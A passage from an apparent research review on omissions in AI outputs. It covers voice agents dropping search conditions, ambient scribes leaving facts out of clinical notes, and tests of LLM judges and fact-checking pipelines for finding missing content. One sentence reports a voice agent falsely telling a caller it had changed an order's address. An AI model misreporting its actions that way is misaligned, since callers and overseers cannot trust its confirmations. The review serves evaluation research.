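| Held but not used | 197 | 93% |
| Unclear | 222 | 55% |

For the last column, Dokme and Heck ran a further test in which they added only the name of the missing condition, such as "price", to the model's search and let the model fill in the value. This restored nearly all of the conditions that the model seemed to hold but not use. Llama-8B showed the same pattern at lower rates, with the test restoring 49% of the unused conditions and 13% of the forgotten ones.

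"Forgotten" is too strong for some of these cases, since Qwen restored almost half after seeing only the condition's name. The two tests also overlap, because both supply that name. Dokme and Heck therefore treat the categories as practical diagnoses and do not claim they correspond to separate mechanisms inside the model. The results still make it unlikely that lost information explains every dropped condition.

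The researchers also built a program that uses the classifier to spot missing conditions and fills in their values from the user's words. Averaged over five models, the share of searches with exactly the right conditions rose from 32% to 62%, but completed tasks rose only from 27% to 37%. Even when given correct searches, the models completed just 42% of tasks, so most failures had other causes. The program needs access to a model's internal activity, which customers of a closed voice service don't normally have. The study gives no rate for dropped conditions in commercial voice agents.

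### When the caller can still repair the gap

Callers can respond to silence immediately, although they may not know whether the agent has already acted. They can also catch a wrong detail if the agent repeats it, such as by offering flights to Rome instead of Milan. A missing detail is probably harder to catch. These tests used recordings or simulated people, so they don't measure how often real callers catch these failures. Ray and colleagues describe their simulated caller as more patient than a real one, with a perfect memory.

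Developers can check much more than a caller can. For a restaurant booking, for example, OpenAI's *Voice agent evaluation* recommends comparing the original audio, the request after any corrections, the tool call, the final booking and the spoken confirmation. The caller usually hears only the confirmation, which may be false. In the jigsaw call, the agent also claimed to have changed the address on an order when it had not.

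The best time to catch an omission is just before the agent acts. The shop's rules in τ-Voice require the agent to list the details of any change and get a "yes" before making it. If the agent leaves the price limit out of a restaurant search, the caller can ask for another search, but correcting an omission after a payment or a non-refundable booking may not recover the money.

Some of the shop's rules prevent a second try even when no money is at stake. The agent can change the items in an unshipped order only once, and cannot change or cancel the order after that. If a caller asks to replace both a jigsaw and a lamp and the agent replaces only the jigsaw, the original lamp will still arrive, and the caller can return it only after delivery.

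## Clinical notes drafted from live consultations

An ambient AI scribe records a medical consultation in the background and drafts the clinical note from it. The doctor then checks, edits and signs the draft, with more time to find an omission than a caller has with a voice assistant. But by the time the doctor reviews the draft, the patient has usually left and the doctor may have seen several others. Colleagues who rely on the note later weren't at the consultation, so they can't check the note against their own memory of it.

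### How a conversation becomes a note

NHS England, in *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2026), lists what these products do. They typically work in this order:

1. A phone or other microphone records the conversation. The product may filter out noise and cut long silences or interruptions.
2. A speech recogniser turns the audio into a transcript, sometimes with a label for each speaker.
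3. A language model condenses the transcript into a note, often under the headings of a template.
4. The product may also add clinical codes, draft a referral letter or enter the note in the patient's record.

If a doctor presses on a patient's abdomen and doesn't describe the result, the microphone has nothing to record. Some developers are therefore adding cameras. The scribe in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) used video as well as sound to take medication histories in simulated interviews. It made 46 errors in 2,160 details, and 36 of them were commission errors.

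Speech recognition seems to cause only a minority of the errors in notes. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 14 simulated consultations to five scribes. Four supplied transcripts, which averaged 13.9 potentially important errors per case. About a fifth of these, or two to three per case, reached the note. But the notes averaged 16.4 errors per case. The fifth scribe did much worse than the others and raised that average, but most errors probably still arose after transcription.

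*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports an omission that speech recognition could not have caused, because the note-writing product had received the doctor's words in a finished transcript. The doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. The same product left out stated diagnoses in 22 consultations, in both of its note formats. Fox and colleagues attribute the problem to the product's note format.

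Other losses are less regular. Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, gave ChatGPT-4 each of 14 case transcripts three times. On average, only 53% of the expected details were correct in all three notes, and nearly 30% were correct in just one or two. The model is now old, but the result shows why a doctor may not be able to learn which facts a scribe tends to miss.

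### How long the recording lasts

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows clinics to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless they need them to monitor the tool. A doctor who signs a summary without noticing an omission may therefore trigger the deletion of the only evidence of it. If a patient asks for a copy of their data before the deletion, the clinic should pause it.

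American hospitals set their own periods for keeping recordings, even when they use the same supplier, as with these three that use Abridge's scribe. UChicago Medicine's *AI in the exam room* says the hospital never keeps recordings for more than a week and often deletes them the same day. UC Davis Health's *Clinical Note-Taking Technology* and UCHealth's *Automated appointment notes from your provider* both give 30 days, and the latter adds that clinicians may refer to the recording while they write.

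Even when a recording exists, the person who needs it may not be able to use it. Microsoft keeps audio and transcripts for up to 90 days, according to its *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot*. But nurses who use the product cannot play the audio back, and according to Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs*, they can see the transcript only during the current shift. (Nuance's *Dragon Copilot FAQs (nurse managers)* gives 48 hours.) A nurse who wonders a week later whether a patient mentioned a fall cannot look it up, although Microsoft may still have the recording.

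The doctor therefore has a second chance to catch an omission while the draft is open and they remember the visit. Recovering the missing detail becomes much harder once the doctor has signed the note and the clinic has deleted the audio, though the patient may still be able to supply it. UChicago Medicine encourages patients to read their notes and report mistakes, but patients may not realise that a missing detail matters.

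### A census of three scribes

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes. Clinicians and actors had recorded 57 of the consultations in the style of British primary care, 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the team wrote the other 40. Two scribes received replayed audio, while the third received transcripts and wrote each note in two formats. The scribes produced 565 notes in total.

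The search for errors was almost entirely automated:

1. Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times. Eleven passes each looked for one kind of error, and the last looked for anything else. They produced 13,678 suspected errors, of which the model rated 5,898 important enough to continue.
2. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each compared every remaining suspicion with the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject it if they could reasonably defend doing so.
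3. A suspicion counted as verified if both models kept it. If they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

This left 618 verified findings. At least one appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%), and 15.4% of notes had a verified omission (12.0% to 19.0%). Commission errors were more common than omissions: the panel verified 207 findings of wrong content and 181 of added content, compared with 143 of omission. These counts include repeats because several passes could find the same error. Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

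Some of the omissions could clearly matter. In one consultation, the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered. The note included a new prescription but no allergy status.

The overall rate of 31.3% is specific to this mix of consultations. Verified failures appeared in 43.4% of notes from the British recordings and 13.5% of notes from ten of the scenarios the team wrote. The scribes also had no patient records, which probably led them to invent names and dates. Without those two kinds of commission error, the overall rate falls to 24.8%. Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells evaluation tools, so they benefit if buyers worry about undetected errors, but they released their prompts and all 618 findings.

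Two doctors checked samples without knowing the panel's decisions. One, a study author, upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a different sample. But their samples also included 13 suspected errors that the panel had rejected, and the doctors judged all 13 to be genuine. The doctors may have tended to agree with anything presented as an error, or the panel may have rejected many real errors.

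### Why few suspected omissions survived

The panel was much harder to convince about missing facts than about wrong doses.

| Suspected error | Sent to the panel | Verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 37 (32.2%) |
| Fabricated content | 395 | 97 (24.6%) |
| Missing fact | 1,284 | 78 (6.1%) |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 46 (5.2%) |
| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 25 (4.5%) |

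The missing-fact row covers only the pass that looked specifically for omissions. The total of 143 also includes omissions from the open search.

A model can check a dose by comparing two numbers, but to verify an omission it must confirm that the fact appears nowhere in the note, then judge whether the note needed it. An instruction to reject anything doubtful therefore removes more reported omissions than reported dose errors, even when both are real.

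Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 40 of the suspected omissions that the panel had rejected. It classified 17 as too unimportant to count, nine as unnecessary in that kind of note, ten as recorded elsewhere in the note, three as wrongly rejected and one as unfounded. GPT-5.5 had also been on the panel, so it was partly assessing its own decisions. The physician author reviewed ten of the rejections and agreed with the panel on all eight they felt able to judge.

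The panel did not seem to apply a stricter test to omissions it considered important. It verified 15.3% of them, close to the 15.7% for important suspicions of every kind. But it rated fewer omissions as important, so the result depends heavily on that earlier judgement. If the panel had verified missing facts as often as fabricated content, the count in the table would have been about 316 instead of 78, and omissions would have been the largest group.

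### What the human audits counted

Omissions appear far more dominant in earlier audits, in which people judged the notes. The table includes two such audits not yet discussed. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) had junior doctors act out 11 scripted consultations and look for errors in the drafts. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked 31 doctors at UC Davis Health to assess notes from their own appointments in July and August 2024.

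| Audit | Notes | Basis for deciding what was missing | Omissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernberg and colleagues | 42, by ChatGPT-4 | Experts' checklist for each case | 86.3% of errors |
| Anderson and colleagues | 70, by five scribes | The same experts' checklists | 76.3% of errors |
| Biro and colleagues | 44, by two scribes | Review by doctors who had just acted the scene | 83% and 54% of errors |
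| Taylor and colleagues | 356, from real visits | What the treating doctor would have included | 18% of notes |
| Fox and colleagues | 565, by three scribes | Strict AI panel | 23.1% of findings, 15.4% of notes |

The top two rows are not independent evidence, because Anderson and colleagues reused the simulated cases and checklists from the ChatGPT-4 study. A checklist also makes omissions easy to count, since the scorer marks whether each expected detail is there, whereas a doctor reading a note has no such list.

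The 18% and 15.4% are both shares of notes, but their similarity is only weak support for either figure, since they come from two very different methods that probably both undercount and happened to give similar results. Taylor and colleagues relied on doctors who usually reviewed their notes a few hours after the visit and could have forgotten what was missing. Fox and colleagues used models with the full transcript and a strict standard.

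### Why the rates cannot be compared

Suppose a scribe writes one note for each of ten consultations. Each transcript has 100 sentences, and each case has a checklist of 25 key details. One note lacks four of the details, another lacks two, and the notes also contain two wrong doses. Each missing detail comes from one sentence of the transcript.

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Notes with at least one omission | 2/10 = 20% |
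| Transcript sentences omitted | 6/1,000 = 0.6% |
| Key details omitted | 6/250 = 2.4% |
| Omissions per case | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| Omissions as a share of all errors | 6/8 = 75% |

All five figures describe the same ten notes. If six notes had one omission each, the first figure would rise to 60% and the others would not change. If the supplier corrected the two wrong doses, the last figure would rise to 100%, even though the notes had improved.

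The published figures measure different things, so they cannot show which scribe leaves out the most. Anderson and colleagues found that 26.3% of key details were missing or wrong, and Kernberg and colleagues counted 23.6 errors per case. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors marked 3.45% of transcript sentences as omitted.

The share of errors that are omissions can also mislead when the method is the same. In the study by Biro and colleagues, two products each wrote 22 notes. Omissions were 55 of the first product's 66 errors and 33 of the second's 61, an average of 2.5 and 1.5 per note. The second product's share was lower partly because it omitted less and partly because it had more misplaced or irrelevant text.

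NHS England tells buyers to ask suppliers for evidence on the rate of errors and omissions but does not specify a denominator, so the supplier in the example could truthfully answer 0.6% or 20%.

### How complete a short note should be

A good note leaves out most of what people say, so it is hard to decide which of the missing facts belonged in it. In the recordings Anderson and colleagues used, consultations averaged over 13 minutes and notes averaged 444 words.

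In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper mainly about automated checking, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. The British notes averaged 10.7, with missing facts the most common kind, and the American notes averaged 7.1. Clinicians may have left out some of the missing facts deliberately. The census panel did not score any clinician-written notes, so the two studies do not settle whether scribes omit more than doctors do.

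The choice of standard can change the result more than the choice of scribe. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rejudge 1,295 suspected errors from 115 notes, this time with an instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The share of suspected errors kept rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with a verified failure rose from 27.8% under the strict panel to 96.5% under the lenient instruction.

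A strict standard for what counts as an omission suits a published failure rate because it leaves few findings open to dispute. If every unrecorded remark counted, suppliers would have a reason to produce longer notes, which can make an allergy easier to miss. Doctors warned about every trivial gap may also stop reading the warnings.

A good argument for the lenient standard is that nobody can be sure during the visit which facts will matter. A patient's remark about tiredness may seem minor until they return three months later having lost weight. The doctor can add the remark to the note in a few seconds while they still remember it, but may be unable to once the recording is gone. The strict panel also accepted a fact that appeared anywhere in the note. If a penicillin allergy is in the history but the allergy section is empty, a colleague who checks only that section will miss it.

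A clinic can use both standards. The lenient one makes sense for a draft, which is easy to correct and whose source may still exist, and the strict one for comparing products or reporting serious failures. Rates from the two standards should not be compared.

### What is known about harm and corrections

These audits rated the harm an error could cause if nobody corrected it, but none followed patients to see whether an omission changed their care.

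In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, doctors rated each error from 0 to 5. Of the 64 notes with omissions, 28 had the lowest rating above zero, including one that left out a discussion of supplements. Seven had a rating of 4 or 5. One left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication, and another left out a CT scan the doctor had discussed. These seven made up 2% of the notes the doctors assessed, but they were drafts in which the doctors had just found the omissions.

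Anderson and colleagues identified 13 errors that could cause severe harm or death, and nine involved omissions. For example, two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. The only error they rated as potentially fatal combined an omission with a commission error. A doctor had ordered immediate hospital admission and a named antibiotic for a patient with sepsis. The note listed admission as something to consider, made antibiotics conditional on confirming an infection, and omitted the drug and dose.

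Little is known about how often doctors correct such gaps. Taylor and colleagues obtained the supplier's editing data for 960 notes, and doctors had left 14.9% of them unchanged. In the median note, the doctor changed 9% of the words, but individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. These figures don't show whether anyone restored a missing fact, because an unchanged note may have been complete and a heavily edited one may reflect the doctor's taste in wording. An important correction can also be small, since adding "allergic to aspirin" to a 444-word note would change less than 1% of it.

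Biro and colleagues suggest that omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to catch because, as with dictation, finding them depends on memory. This is plausible, but they did not test it. In a companion paper, Fox and colleagues cite a later experiment by Biro's team in which doctors reviewed notes with planted errors and caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though not necessarily most of either.

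Doctors who report on or audit their own AI-drafted notes cannot count the omissions they overlook. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British GPs in August 2025, 32% of the 141 scribe users said they saw errors often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians who audited their own notes found that omissions were infrequent and considered the scribe safe if someone examined every note.

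As Fox and colleagues explain, a scribe that only summarises consultations is not a medical device in Great Britain as long as a clinician reviews the summary. NHS England asks clinics to report safety concerns through local incident systems, but someone has to notice an omission before they can report it. A doctor who asks a patient the same question at the next visit, because the answer is not in the notes, may never learn that the scribe left it out.

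## Testing whether a second model can find what is missing

A doctor may not notice that a draft note lacks an allergy, so a clinic could have a second language model compare the note with the transcript before the doctor reads it. Companies already use models this way, as "LLM judges", to check more output than people have time to read. A missing allergy leaves no text in the note for the judge to flag, as a wrong dose would. Researchers have tested whether models can find omissions, usually by deleting something and asking the model what is missing.

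### Comparing a text with an incomplete copy

The easiest version of this task gives the model both the original text and the incomplete copy. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models this way, deleting about 10% of the lines from each original and asking the models to list exactly the missing lines. The 4,302 examples came from poems, number sequences and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code.

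A model could name every missing line by copying out the whole original, so counting the lines it found is not enough. Fu and colleagues used the F1 score, which also penalises wrong answers:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrongly listed + missed)

Suppose a poem of 100 lines has lost 10 of them. A model that lists eight of the missing lines, plus four that are still there, scores 16 / (16 + 4 + 2) = 73%. A model that copies out all 100 lines scores 20 / (20 + 90) = 18%.

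Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on had the best average across the three types of text, at 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on numbers and 87.3% on poems but only 30.9% on code changes, where no model scored above 40%. An ordinary program that compares two files line by line would make no mistakes on any of the three types.

The models were far better at finding added lines than missing ones. Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code changes and tested three of the models again. All three scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. Their scores on missing lines were lower by an average of 56.9%. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a sentence about Hogwarts stands out in code even to someone who has never seen the original, while deleting a line of verse leaves two ordinary lines next to each other.

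The researchers also varied how much of the text they deleted, up to half. The models tended to do worse when less was missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can copy several consecutive missing lines in one go, while scattered gaps interrupt it. If so, a note with a single missing fact is closer to the hard end of the range.

### Why a gap might be hard for a model to find

Fu and colleagues offer a hypothesis based on attention, the mechanism that current language models use to relate parts of a text to each other. Each piece of text gets a key, a set of numbers that the model matches against what it is searching for. Attention can land on an inserted line because that line has keys, but a deleted line has none in the copy, so the model has to work out that a line in the original has no counterpart.

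To test this, the team marked every gap with the words "missing line". Average scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick.

The gains are consistent with the hypothesis, but also with other explanations. Markers show where the gaps are and how many there are, which would help any reader, however it compared the texts. Markers also can't serve as a remedy, because whoever places them must already know what is missing.

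### Newer scores on the same test

The newest of these models date from early 2025. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with Claude 4 Sonnet as part of a study of whether AI agents can reproduce published results. An agent wrote the software that ran the test, but Claude 4 Sonnet had to find the missing lines itself. It took the test once with the original instructions for each type of text and once with more general ones.

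| Text | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning (2025) | Claude 4 Sonnet, original instructions | Claude 4 Sonnet, general instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 72.7% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Numbers | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Code changes | 40.0% | 44.7% | 23.4% |
| Average | 69.6% | 81.1% | 74.0% |

Finding omissions in poems and numbers is nearly solved. The low scores on code come from false alarms rather than missed lines. With the original instructions, Claude 4 Sonnet found 99.9% of the missing lines of code, but it listed about 13 lines per example when fewer than four were missing. With the general instructions, it listed 26. In practice, so many false alarms can be just as unhelpful as overlooking omissions.

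The score also depended heavily on how the team ran the test. In the first full run, the model stopped following its instructions on long inputs and scored 71.3% over all lines combined. The team then split the work into smaller batches, checked the format of each and reran those that failed, which raised the score to 96.1%.

Claude 4 Sonnet is no longer one of the strongest models, so current ones may well do better. But Fu and colleagues warned in advance that solving their test would not show that models can handle omissions in general. Their test deleted exact lines from a text and supplied the complete text for comparison. A clinical note condenses a conversation into different words, and there is no complete version of the note to check it against.

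### Clinical notes with one known fact removed

Fox and colleagues tested that harder case in the companion paper to their census of AI scribes. The judge saw a transcript and a note, and had to decide whether the note was sound. To know the right answer, the researchers needed notes with one known fault. They could not use clinicians' notes as they stood, since they had found important discrepancies in every one they checked, so they built their own pairs:

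1. A model listed the facts in a consultation from the transcript alone, and three further model checks audited the list.
2. The team used the list to repair the clinician's note. The result was the clean note.
3. They made a copy of the clean note with one fact removed or, for comparison, with one piece of content added or altered.
4. Models from different developers checked each removal. If the fact was still there, or the note no longer read naturally, the team threw the pair away.

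This produced 500 pairs, 298 with an omission and 202 with a commission error. Removing every trace of a fact was difficult. The checkers rejected 55 of 126 attempts, mostly because some trace remained or the note read oddly. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. For example, a drug allergy deleted from the patient's history may still appear in the reasons for choosing a different drug.

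Fox and colleagues therefore kept some partial removals and labelled them. Of the 293 omissions in the main evaluation, 150 left no trace, 86 left a fragment, and 57 left a full second mention elsewhere in the note.

The main weakness is that the team used its own standard for what counts as an omission. Nobody outside the project has confirmed that a doctor would call each of these notes deficient.

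### Telling two notes apart, and judging one alone

Because every flawed note has a clean twin, Fox and colleagues could ask whether a judge at least rates the flawed one lower. They call this paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = (pairs with the flawed note rated lower + half of the ties) / all pairs

A judge that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. In one design, the judge gave each note a single score from 0 to 10. It rated the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs, the same in 63%, and higher in 10%. With ties counted as half, its result was 0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585.

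The researchers tried eight designs, which combined three choices: whether to ask only about support in the transcript or also about completeness, whether to request a verdict or a score, and whether to ask once or eight times. The designs achieved 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

A clinic, though, has only one note, with no clean version to compare it with, and needs to know whether to flag it. The last two columns below show how often five of the designs flagged notes with an omission and how often they flagged clean notes.

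| What the judge had to do | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say whether the note is supported, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Say whether it is supported and complete, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| The same, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Score support and completeness, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
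| The same, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The second judge flagged 40.3% of the notes with omissions, but it also flagged nearly a third of the clean notes, so a flag from it is very weak evidence that something is missing. Asking about completeness mostly made the judge more likely to flag any note.

All of these figures come from one GPT-family model with reasoning switched off and a short limit on its answers. Fox and colleagues repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model. The gap remained, with scores of 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. But on single notes, one of the Gemini judges flagged 19% to 21% of the notes with an omission and only 1% to 4% of the clean ones, so we can't say that a judge with a simple prompt never helps. The Gemini model could not run without reasoning, so the test doesn't show whether the model or the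 reasoning made the difference.

### Changes that helped little

Fox and colleagues studied a commercial judge whose instructions said that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line did not improve the judge's paired discrimination on omissions, which went from 0.518 to 0.505. Telling it to report omissions raised the figure to 0.556. The judge then flagged 25.6% of the notes with an omission, about twice as many as before, but it also flagged 12.1% of the clean notes.

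They also used GEPA, a program that tests a prompt, has a language model read about the prompt's mistakes, and rewrites the prompt accordingly. For the best of the eight designs, the new prompt seemed better on the notes that GEPA used to choose it. But on 47 consultations that GEPA had not used, the design's paired discrimination changed by 0.004.

With a large reasoning budget, a judge that scored support and completeness improved from 0.570 to 0.670 on omissions in those 47 consultations. It also got better at spotting added and altered content, so the difference between the two kinds of error did not shrink. The same budget barely improved the results of a carefully written prompt with eight worked examples.

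Fox and colleagues think these changes failed because the judge still had to answer "Is anything missing?" with nothing specific to look for. This explanation resembles the attention hypothesis but doesn't depend on it, because a person with a 13-minute transcript and a half-page note would also find that question harder than "Does the note mention the clindamycin allergy?"

### Listing the facts, then checking each one

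The approach that worked best turns the open question into many small ones:

1. A model reads the transcript, without the note, and lists the clinically important facts. In one set of tests it found about 39 per consultation.
2. Another step removes facts that are duplicated or that the transcript does not support, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A model checks whether each fact is in the note. If the answer is no, it takes a second look and has to back up any change with a quotation.
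4. Software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This pipeline flagged 72 of the 293 notes that had an omission (24.6%) and 3 of the 112 clean notes (2.7%). It found 39.7% of the omissions the researchers had graded critical. Each flag includes the missing fact, so a doctor can check it in seconds.

In the last step, the rule about critical facts finds more omissions than flagging notes with low average coverage. On the 47 held-out consultations, the rule found 20.6% of the omissions and average coverage found 7.6%, using the same checks and at the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Averaging does worse because one missing fact in 38 hardly changes an average. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%.

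The list of facts alone does not explain the improvement either. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination rose only from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline that gave a separate answer for each fact reached 0.786.

A single prompt can follow the same procedure. GEPA wrote one in an early search, telling the judge to list the facts and check them one by one. It performed poorly at first because the judge's short answer left no room for this. With a large reasoning budget, and counting only notes flagged in at least two of three runs, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the clean ones. A single run found slightly more omissions but wrongly flagged up to 9.8% of clean notes. The prompt costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline, but it returns only a score,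 so the doctor has to work out what is missing.

An obvious objection to these results is that the researchers made the test by listing facts from transcripts, then found that the same method was the best way to pass it. But a separate checker, with different prompts and a different model for listing facts, did about as well on the paired measure. The researchers also gave a doctor ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without saying which had given which verdict, and the doctor agreed with the pipeline every time. However, the doctor was a co-author of the study, and ten notes is a small sample.

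Both methods also mostly miss an omission when a second mention of the fact survives elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. The information is still in these notes, but in 55 of the 61 in the full collection it was under a different heading, where a colleague in a hurry may not look. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they have not tried it.

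The pipeline is also poor at catching invented content. A note can contain every fact on the list and also a fabricated examination, so a clinic would still need an ordinary judge to look for commission errors.

### What the rates would mean for 1,000 notes

Suppose 154 of 1,000 notes have an omission, the 15.4% rate that Fox and colleagues verified in their census. If the test results carried over exactly, the methods would perform as follows.

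| Method | Omissions found | Omissions missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Unflagged notes with an omission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of the eight ordinary judges | 13 | 141 | 55 | 19% | 15.1% |
| Pipeline | 38 | 116 | 23 | 62% | 12.4% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks | 57 | 97 | 52 | 52% | 10.9% |

The pipeline would find 38 of the 154 omissions (24.6%) and miss 116. It would also raise 23 false alarms in the other 846 cases (2.7%). A doctor who checked all 61 flags would find that most of them were real omissions, which seems well worth the time.

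The last column is less encouraging, because a note that the pipeline passes still has a 12.4% chance of an omission, compared with 15.4% before any check. Putting a green tick on such notes in an app would be a mistake, because doctors might then read them less carefully and miss more than the pipeline finds.

### The thresholds failed on real notes

Each test note had one planted fault and was otherwise as complete as the researchers could make it. To test both methods on ordinary output, Fox and colleagues ran them on 261 notes from commercial scribes. In their census, they had verified that 87 of these notes contained an omission and that the other 174 contained no error of any kind.

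| Method | Omissions flagged, test notes | False alarms, test notes | Omissions flagged, real notes | False alarms, real notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

At these rates, the pipeline would find about 80 of the 154 omissions in the example but raise about 190 false alarms. The single prompt would find 131 but raise about 374 false alarms. Most clinics would probably switch off a checker that raised so many false alarms.

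Real notes leave out more than the test notes do. The pipeline judged an average of 2.0 facts absent from each real note, compared with 1.1 from each test note, so some of the "false alarms" may be genuine gaps that the strict census panel did not count. In 34 of the 45 notes that it correctly flagged, the pipeline identified the same missing fact that the census had verified, at least according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

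A clinic can adjust the threshold on its own notes, but someone must first check a set of them for omissions, which is work the clinic hoped to avoid. When the researchers adjusted the threshold this way for the single prompt, the prompt found 32.2% of the omissions, with false alarms on 5.2% of the cleared notes. The best ordinary judge found 29.9%, with false alarms on 9.8%, so on real notes most of the advantage was in having fewer false alarms. The researchers had no equivalent result for the pipeline. They also chose the new threshold using the same notes they tested it on, so the results might be worse on new notes.

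### Reviewers that add too much

The same problem appears outside medicine. In the review of answer keys described earlier, a small model caught most of the wrong entries that researchers had added but restored few of the valid ones they had deleted. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* also reports results for larger models. Qwen2.5-14B caught 86% of the additions but 15% of the deletions. The 72B version restored 38% of the deletions, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions to each key that was already complete.

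GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, gave similar results. The researchers gave it two kinds of key, one whose answers were words from a displayed list that fit a simple rule, such as having a double letter, and one whose answers were synonyms. They then subtracted the rate at which it made the same kind of change to a key with nothing wrong.

| Key and planted error | Error found | Same kind of change to a correct key | Difference in points |
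| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words that fit a rule, wrong entry added | 94% | 64% | +30 |
| Words that fit a rule, valid entry deleted | 64% | 54% | +9 |
| Synonyms, wrong entry added | 86% | 65% | +20 |
| Synonyms, valid entry deleted | 57% | 84% | −27 |

A developer who tested the model only on damaged keys would conclude that it restores more than half of the missing entries. When correct keys are included, its success with the word lists can't be distinguished from a habit of adding things. The subtraction is a strict measure, since any unnecessary word counts as a false alarm but only the right word counts as a success. But it is equally strict for both kinds of error, and the wrong entries still score much higher. The synonym results are less reliable because some of the "unnecessary" additions may be real synonyms that the reference dictionary lacks.

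The paper adds a logical argument that applies to people too. A reviewer who can always tell whether a given answer belongs in a key can check every entry and remove the wrong ones. But to find a missing entry, the reviewer first has to think of it, and perfect judgment doesn't help with that. Knowing how many entries there should be would show that something is missing, but not what. Repeated rounds of review can therefore remove errors from a text without restoring anything that was left out.

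Some omissions have an easier solution. Qwen2.5-3B had an F1 score of 0.26 when asked to list the words that fit a rule, but 0.999 when asked to write the rule as a short program that was then run on the list. GPT-5.1's score rose from 0.67 to 0.98 when it was allowed to reason first. If a clinic can state a requirement as a rule, such as "every new prescription has a dose", ordinary software can check it, but no such rule covers everything that mattered in one patient's visit.

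These results also raise a doubt about the pipeline, which depends on a model making a complete list. If the first step misses a fact, no later step will check for it. Fox and colleagues tested this first step on consultations they had written themselves, and the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had noted. That is reassuring, but scripted dialogue is tidy, and the count excludes three consultations whose lists failed the audit. On recordings of doctors with actors, an early version of the extraction prompt produced lists with serious faults in 19 of 57 consultations. Several revisions reduced that to 4.

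### Doctors missed both kinds of error

People do not seem to share the judges' weakness at spotting omissions. Fox and colleagues report that in the planted-error experiment by Biro's team, which used AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors.

The doctors did equally badly on both kinds of error. PcMED Project's summary of the experiment, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, reports that doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors. These figures imply that only about 20 doctors took part, so a moderate difference in performance between the two kinds of error could easily have gone unnoticed.

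The task was also different from checking a note. A doctor who reads a reply to a patient with chest pain can tell from general medical knowledge that it should mention emergency care, but can't tell from that knowledge that this patient stopped taking a blood thinner on Sunday. Fox and colleagues collected published detection rates for human readers, which start at roughly 25% and reach 92% on easier tasks. Their own best methods, at 25% to 37%, fall at the bottom of that range, but no study has given doctors and models the same notes.

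### Whether the check is fast enough for live use

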